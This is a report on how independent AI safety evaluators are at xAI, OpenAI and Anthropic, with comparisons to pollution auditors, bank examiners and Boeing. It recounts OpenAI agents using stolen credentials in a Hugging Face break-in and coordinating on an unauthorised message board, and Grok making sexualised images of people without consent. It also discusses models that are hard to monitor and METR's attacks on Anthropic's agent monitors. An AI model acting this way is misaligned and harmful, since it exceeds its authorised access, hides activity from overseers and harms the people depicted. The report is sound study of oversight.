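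xAI's own rules already banned pornographic images of real people. It had also had a warning. In August 2025 a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's video tool would produce topless footage of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. No published test shows that xAI checked whether the photo-editing feature would undress strangers before it reached X. The European Commission opened an investigation in January that covers, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them.

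The company made its changes after the images had spread. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. On 14 January it announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Late that month, Reuters reporters tested Grok again with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It still produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, in some cases after the reporters had told it that the person did not consent.

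This fault was more obvious than the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and a tester could have found it in an afternoon with a few holiday photographs. The framework dealt with catastrophes, so it would not have required anyone to look for this fault, and the tiny safety team had little capacity to look for other problems.

### The seven questions

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
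| Who employs and pays the evaluators? | Google; outsiders also test some models | Meta, with outside experts "where appropriate" | xAI |
| Who can dismiss them? | Google, which also moved 90 of them to another division | Meta; the Director works under the Chief AI Officer | xAI |
| Who chooses the questions and the time? | Google | The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process | xAI |
| What may they see? | Unknown in detail; some staff feared losing access after the move | Models before Meta adds protections | Unknown |
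| Who receives the findings unedited? | Unclear; an unnamed "governance function" reviews the remaining risk | Unclear; the two executives decide on the basis of the assessments | Unknown |
| Who controls publication? | Google | Meta, which promises to explain redactions | xAI |
| Can a finding delay or stop a launch? | Yes on paper; no known case | Yes on paper; no known case | Unclear; the image feature went out despite an earlier warning |

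### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The grades cover six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms, and governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

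SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only how mature a company's risk management is. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. No company scored above 35%. Meta ranked slightly ahead of Google on this scale but clearly behind it on the other. The two ratings use different criteria, so a small gap on either means little.

Both ratings rest largely on documents that the companies publish, though the Future of Life Institute also surveys the companies. This is fair because every rater can check the same text, and it rewards companies that disclose more. But a company can improve its score by writing a better policy. Meta's 2026 framework, published after both ratings, should earn it a higher mark for naming who decides, although nobody outside the company knows whether the Director of Alignment and Risk has ever refused a launch. A rater who read xAI's framework in December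 2025 would have found thresholds for weapons and lying, but no indication of how Grok would soon alter people's photographs.

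## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to safety experts outside the company. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute, but the dismissals show how easily a company can remove the people who look for faults in its models.

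### The break-in and the six-day investigation

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dispute goes back to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

A company can't investigate an incident like this very credibly on its own, because the employees who know the systems best may have made the mistakes. OpenAI asked METR to examine it. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised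 message board. The three investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI had more control over what the investigators could examine. A letter to Sam Altman from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company dictated the terms and provided data on only a single week. The investigators gave their scope as 26 June to 13 July, so the single week may refer to only some of the records. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal asked whether the company had given METR and Redwood any data about the site.

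Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. Outsiders with six days on site depend heavily on employees who know which records exist and are willing to point them out.

### What the three did at OpenAI

Korbak had joined OpenAI to study chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He had also studied why the Astra models were harder to monitor in this way. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, ran alignment evaluations, took part in the Hugging Face investigation and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang had led a team at UK AISI and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition calling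 for pacing.

Balesni was an evaluator in the ordinary sense, while Korbak and Wang did research and organised safety work that evaluators rely on. Nobody has shown that any of them was among the researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it announced three days before the news of their dismissal.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI's first statement said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, on 8 October, they published their open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an explanation on X.

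| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
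| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said he got nothing in writing and no details of what he had said or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

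OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

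These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it concerned that work. OpenAI may have told Korbak only part of the case against him. He could also have broken a rule while doing what he thought his job required, especially if OpenAI was writing the rules during the investigation.

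Wang's case differs from the other two. By her own account, she did open a sensitive email that was not meant for her. Dismissal seems harsh for an accident she reported at once, but the charge had nothing to do with outside safety groups. If OpenAI wanted to punish her for her views on pacing, it is odd that hundreds of colleagues who signed the petition apparently kept their jobs.

### What has come out since

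More details emerged in mid-October. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

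This is the most specific evidence for OpenAI's side, but it is weaker than it sounds. People who discuss security often set their messages to disappear so that a thief cannot read them later, and Greenblatt was one of the investigators OpenAI had let into its offices. Still, a company has good reason to object when staff discuss sensitive work on a channel that keeps no record. The missing messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the suspicion.

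The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about the technique behind Astra. They argued that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Some of the suspicion on the other side rests on timing. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal criticised OpenAI for releasing Astra although it was "less monitorable", and cited a post on Korbak's X account in a footnote to that passage. A manager might well have resented seeing an employee's post cited in a senator's complaint. But OpenAI had disclosed the problem itself, and there is no public evidence that anyone there objected to the post.

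In their first interview since the dismissals, Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

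The dismissals, the three researchers' roles and OpenAI's general explanation are well documented. The findings of OpenAI's investigation, the policies it says they broke and the contents of the Signal chats are not public. The claim of retaliation is based mainly on what the researchers say they were told and what they inferred from it.

### Why a company keeps secrets from its own allies

OpenAI has strong reasons to control what its safety staff tell outsiders. These employees know about unreleased models, ways around the company's safeguards and unfixed security holes. A rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for some of this information. The risk is real. Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

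Secrecy can also serve safety. If the design of a powerful but hard-to-monitor model gets out, other developers may copy it. A company that cannot rely on its staff to respect limits may also let in fewer outside evaluators. These dangers remain even when an employee means well, because a friend at a nonprofit can lose a phone or pass the information on.

OpenAI also requires confidentiality from outsiders. In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to make it dangerous. It sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. A reviewer under such an agreement at least knows in advance who must approve what, whereas Korbak complains that he had no equally clear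 rule.

### Who else might stay silent

The researchers' main argument is that if conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Careful employees will then avoid much permitted conduct too. An engineer who notices that METR's staff have the wrong log file might once have sent them a quick message, but might now ask a lawyer first or decide that fixing it is someone else's responsibility.

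This could happen even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three researchers. Their colleagues don't know what they did, so they can't tell which conduct to avoid. The most visible facts about two of the three are that they investigated an embarrassing incident and talked to outsiders. OpenAI could reduce the fear without publishing secrets by telling staff which kinds of contact are allowed and who can approve the rest. It may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it could still give them a written explanation, as Balesni has invited it to do.

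It is harder to say how many people the dismissals have silenced, because the evidence comes mostly from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in the answer and no longer work at OpenAI. In late November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still telling reporters they were worried about unreleased models. Anger may make some people speak more, although an anonymous remark to a newspaper is much less useful than a detailed conversation with an expert who can check it.

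If people inside OpenAI stayed silent, the public would lose a lot, because much of what outsiders know about the company's safety problems came from them. According to Constantin, the House Democrats complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress left out the warnings that two employees had given executives before the break-in.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR is among the four outside assessors it announced in November. It is unclear whether METR will get the same candour from its next contact there. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

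### The seven questions

| | The three researchers | The METR and Redwood investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed and paid them? | OpenAI | Their own organisations |
| Who could dismiss them? | OpenAI, with no written reasons by Korbak's account | Their own organisations, though OpenAI could end their access |
| Who chose the questions and the time? | OpenAI, with some freedom for the researchers | OpenAI set the terms, according to the New York Times; six days on site |
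| What could they see? | Internal systems and records, over months | Selected internal records |
| Who received the findings unedited? | Unclear; Balesni discussed his cross-company work with board members | Unclear |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact |
| Could a finding delay or stop a launch? | Only by persuading OpenAI's leaders or board | No; they were studying a past incident |

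The researchers knew far more than the investigators, but their jobs were much less secure, because OpenAI could fire the employees who talked to Greenblatt but not Greenblatt himself. An outside investigation is therefore only partly independent if it relies on people the company can dismiss.

The Safety and Security Committee could better protect senior safety staff by reviewing any dismissal before it takes effect. The committee would see the confidential evidence, so OpenAI would not have to publish it or ask everyone to trust the company. There is no public sign that the committee reviewed these dismissals, and Blumenthal had already asked about its role in overseeing the investigation of the break-in.

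### Jan Leike, Superalignment and the exit agreements

OpenAI had been through a similar argument in 2024. In July 2023 it had set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with management about the company's priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups.

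Leike was not fired, but a company can weaken safety research without dismissing anyone, by splitting up a team or giving it too little computing power to do its work. Leike was well known and soon had a senior job at Anthropic, so he could risk resigning and explaining why, which a junior tester with a visa and a mortgage probably could not.

Many former employees could not speak as freely. That same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth most of what they owned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Within days the company dropped the terms and released most former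 employees from them.

Confidentiality agreements remained in place, and in June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details. That is a fair criticism, but people tend to leave out details that they believe could get them sued.

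The closest precedent for the 2026 case is OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had removed anything sensitive from a safety document before sharing it with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers with a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI later denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had led to his dismissal.

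OpenAI's ban on criticism by former employees was easy to condemn and abolish, because a company has no good reason to use people's own shares to buy their silence about its safety record. Perhaps because the ban was gone, Korbak, Balesni and Wang could publish a four-page letter within about a week of losing their jobs. The rule they were dismissed under is harder to reform, because every AI company needs some limit on what its staff tell outsiders. Whistleblower laws may protect a report to the authorities, but they may not cover a chat with a researcher at a nonprofit. There, OpenAI's staff depend on the company's own rules, and two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the three researchers were still asking it to set those rules out clearly.

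## What banks, aircraft makers and pollution auditors show about independence

OpenAI could dismiss the safety researchers who talked to outsiders because it employed them. Other industries have dealt for decades with checkers who depend on the people they check, and both AI companies and their critics draw on that experience. Anthropic has likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised experiment on how to hire and pay auditors, which economists ran at textile factories in western India.

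### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

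Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor despite the system's formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

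Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Over two years, they made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept them.
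- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

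Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent checkers to a sample of factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the checkers found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

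Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones put less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity. It imposed them mainly for readings many times over the limit, so factories slightly above it had little to fear from an honest audit.

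The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A central pool does little if factories can still choose a friendly auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

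Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution just as the bonus started, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. But nobody randomised its timing, so another change that season could explain the rise. The researchers also ruled out extra income alone as the reason auditors became honest, since firms working under both systems would then have improved in both.

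If AI developers copied only the easiest part of the reform, paying into a common fund but still choosing their own evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's business. The law also required Gujarat's factories to be audited, whereas an AI company that disliked its assigned evaluator could usually withdraw from a voluntary scheme.

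### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its guiding principle for checking these models is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on the checkers' incentives, competence and influence.

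By this definition, the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering update were competent and had no obvious reason to stay quiet, but had too little influence.

The supervisors also suggested judging checkers' influence by looking for actual cases in which their work led the bank to change a model or how it used one. AI companies could publish a similar record without revealing secrets. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee disclosed how many launches it had delayed or changed, outsiders would know much more about it than they do now.

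Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validated a model should generally not have built it, used it or had any stake in whether it passed. If they found significant problems, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it had fixed them. The supervisors wanted to judge independence by what the validators did, and did not treat a separate department as proof of it.

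Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance, on which banks had relied heavily. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for checkers with enough independence and standing to get changes made. But the supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also give more weight to the rigour of a review than to a bank's organisational structure, and they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before it has been validated, with extra controls.

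There is a good argument that rigour matters more than structure, since a separate department can still approve everything. But outsiders can check who reports to whom much more easily than they can check whether a review was rigorous.

The new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, including chatbots, because the technology is new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the supervisors planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. AI companies can borrow the principle of effective challenge, but the bank supervisors don't offer a tested way of applying it to a model like Claude.

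### Examiners who work inside the bank

The largest US banks have government examiners who work in their offices all year. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot send them away. Their agencies can fine the bank, remove its executives and order it to stop a practice. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have recently supervised.

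Despite these powers, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York often deferred to the banks they supervised. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later described the assignment to the Senate. He had unrestricted access and wrote a confidential 27-page report, which has since become public.

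Some of the deference came from working closely with bankers. Bloomberg News reported that examiners relied on good relationships to do their jobs and often believed that "a non-confrontational style" would help. An examiner who needs an obscure file will probably get it sooner from a banker who likes them. But an examiner who relies on that goodwill may hesitate to write something that would end it.

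Other causes lay within the New York Fed. Managers made decisions by consensus, and several layers of vetting weakened findings, according to Common Dreams (2014). Examiners were afraid to make a mistake or contradict their superiors. Even a tough examiner might therefore have had little effect, because colleagues at headquarters could soften the report before it reached anyone who would act on it.

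Beim studied one institution after a disaster, when it was easy to see which warnings examiners should have pressed. His report cannot show how much their deference contributed to the crisis, or whether examiners based elsewhere would have done better. But the problem seems to have continued after his report. In 2014 a U.S. Senate hearing covered complaints from former employees about the teams examining JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs.

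An outside evaluator working inside an AI company has a much weaker position than a bank examiner. The evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company, and they cannot question anyone under oath or impose a fine. They therefore have more reason to stay on good terms with the company. However, evaluators can negotiate the right to publish their findings, which may give them an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings normally stay confidential.

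Beim's findings also suggest that evaluators' own employers need to protect disagreement. For example, an evaluation organisation could let the evaluator who worked inside the AI company record a dissent that nobody else may edit.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. It does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. This practice is nearly universal in manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

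The FAA used to appoint many of these people individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a later programme, Boeing itself chose and managed these "authorised representatives". An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

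Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) explains. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

They also found several cases in which representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016, for instance, a representative raised concerns within Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, with results he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond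 within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the test, and it did not.

Using only government employees would not have solved the whole problem. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and the manufacturer may not stop these employees from talking to the FAA. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

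An expert panel created under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation. The law had made it harder to interfere with the representatives' work, but they were still Boeing employees, and managers could still influence their salaries and who would be furloughed first.

The right to talk to the regulator is especially relevant to AI after Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contacts with METR. A law like the one for aircraft would at least establish whom AI testers may always contact. METR is not a regulator, so the law would have to name a public body or approve particular outside groups.

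The comparison has limits. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and it has detailed rules for deciding. Boeing's representatives acted for the government, whereas a tester at OpenAI or Google normally acts only for the company. The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail when a manufacturer is in a hurry and the regulator gives way, but flying had become much safer during decades of delegation.

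### The case for internal auditors

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The first is the people who run the business and take the risks, such as a bank's traders. The second is specialists who set limits and monitor them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two manage risk properly. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, usually through a committee, so the managers they criticise should not control what the directors hear.

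At an AI company, the people who train models and sell products would be in the first line. Safety teams and advisers such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would mostly be in the second. An internal auditor would not normally repeat their tests. Similarly, the Federal Reserve says that internal audit at banks generally judges whether the checks on models are rigorous and effective, without repeating them.

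Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in 2023 that developers of frontier AI need an internal audit function. He wrote that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow established good practice in managing risk. Internal auditors could find procedures that were not working, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett accepted that an internal audit function might not be enough but considered it an obvious first step.

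An internal auditor at OpenAI with access to both the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the chief executive's decision could tell the board's committee when the two differed. Before the GPT-4o launch, an auditor might also have warned the directors that the group would have little time to study the results.

In 2013, after a series of banking failures and scandals, a British parliamentary commission concluded that banks' three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by appointing an auditor whom senior researchers ignore.

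Internal auditors can also miss a fault that the company's procedures do not cover. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had run its required tests would have found nothing wrong with the flattering update. To notice that a test for sycophancy was missing, the auditor would have needed considerable technical knowledge to judge whether OpenAI was running the right tests.

### The seven questions

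| | Gujarat's auditors | New York Fed examiners | Boeing's representatives before the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employed and paid them? | Audit firms; the factory paid under the old system and a central pool under the new one | The New York Fed | Boeing |
| Who could dismiss them? | The factory under the old system, but not under the new one | The New York Fed | Boeing |
| Who chose the questions and the time? | The audit rules set the format and the number of visits | Bank supervisors | The FAA set the rules, but Boeing had a production schedule |
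| What could they see? | Pollution on dates arranged in advance | All of the bank's affairs | Boeing's internal information |
| Who received the findings unedited? | The factory and the regulator | Their managers; several layers of vetting followed | Boeing; some concerns never reached the FAA |
| Who controlled publication? | Unclear; the reports went to the regulator | Bank supervisors | Boeing and the FAA |
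| Could a finding stop the activity? | Yes, if the regulator acted on it | Yes, through an order from the supervisors | Yes, if the FAA refused certification |

### Testing without an agreed standard

The Gujarat experiment worked because people agreed on what to measure and how. The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and back-checkers used the same methods. Two honest teams visiting at about the same time should have got similar results, so a large and consistent gap was evidence of cheating.

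AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Each developer writes its own thresholds, and the results depend on which tools testers give the model and how hard they try to bring out its abilities. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first team missed, the first team may have been lenient, but it may also have been less skilled or had less time.

Back-checks could still be useful. A second team could repeat a company's test on the same version of the model and find that the company had left out its worst results. But repeating the test would not show that a model is safe if it passes.

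Banks offer a closer comparison because their models also involve a lot of judgement. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended back-testing, which means comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened. AI companies could back-test their own predictions. For example, the Anthropic staff surveyed in February 2026 predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and someone could have checked that prediction in May. Back-testing would not work for predictions about catastrophes, which are rare and which safety evaluations are supposed to prevent.

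The lack of a standard also makes it harder for evaluators to resist pressure. An auditor in Gujarat who had taken a proper reading could point to the number, but an AI evaluator often has to defend a judgement on which reasonable experts disagree. If the evaluator softens that judgement to please the company, outsiders may never be able to tell. Who pays and can dismiss the evaluator therefore matters even more in AI, although measuring whether a reform had made evaluators more honest would be much harder than in Gujarat.

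## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit whose staff Anthropic has compared to bank examiners. It began as the testing team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It relies on grants and donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free tokens, the units by which they measure and sell the use of their models.

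In its early years, METR tried to correct people who took it for an auditor. It said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It did not want the public to assume that it had an official role at every company and would speak up if anything alarming happened.

### From testing models to checking the company's arguments

Much of METR's work is testing models shortly before release. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic let METR use the model through an API for ten business days. It also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR (2026) disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

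In October 2025 METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's evaluators read the report with and without its redactions, along with a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. They also interviewed employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report.

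METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory reason its way to harmful actions "instinctually", without writing anything down that the tests would catch, although METR thought this unlikely. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. METR also judged the small redactions reasonable. But it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

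METR (2025) then planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, much as it had when assessing Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic still gave METR far more data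 three months later.

### The terms announced in October 2026

In the first of his essays on pacing AI development, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

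Anthropic announced the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and internal tools, with access close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators could read this material and tell the public what they concluded from it.

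Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) calls these exceptions limited. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has had something removed, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This right is valuable because otherwise readers could not tell a weak argument from a strong one whose best evidence had been removed.

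Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Accenture will test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. It described embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's, but acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it.

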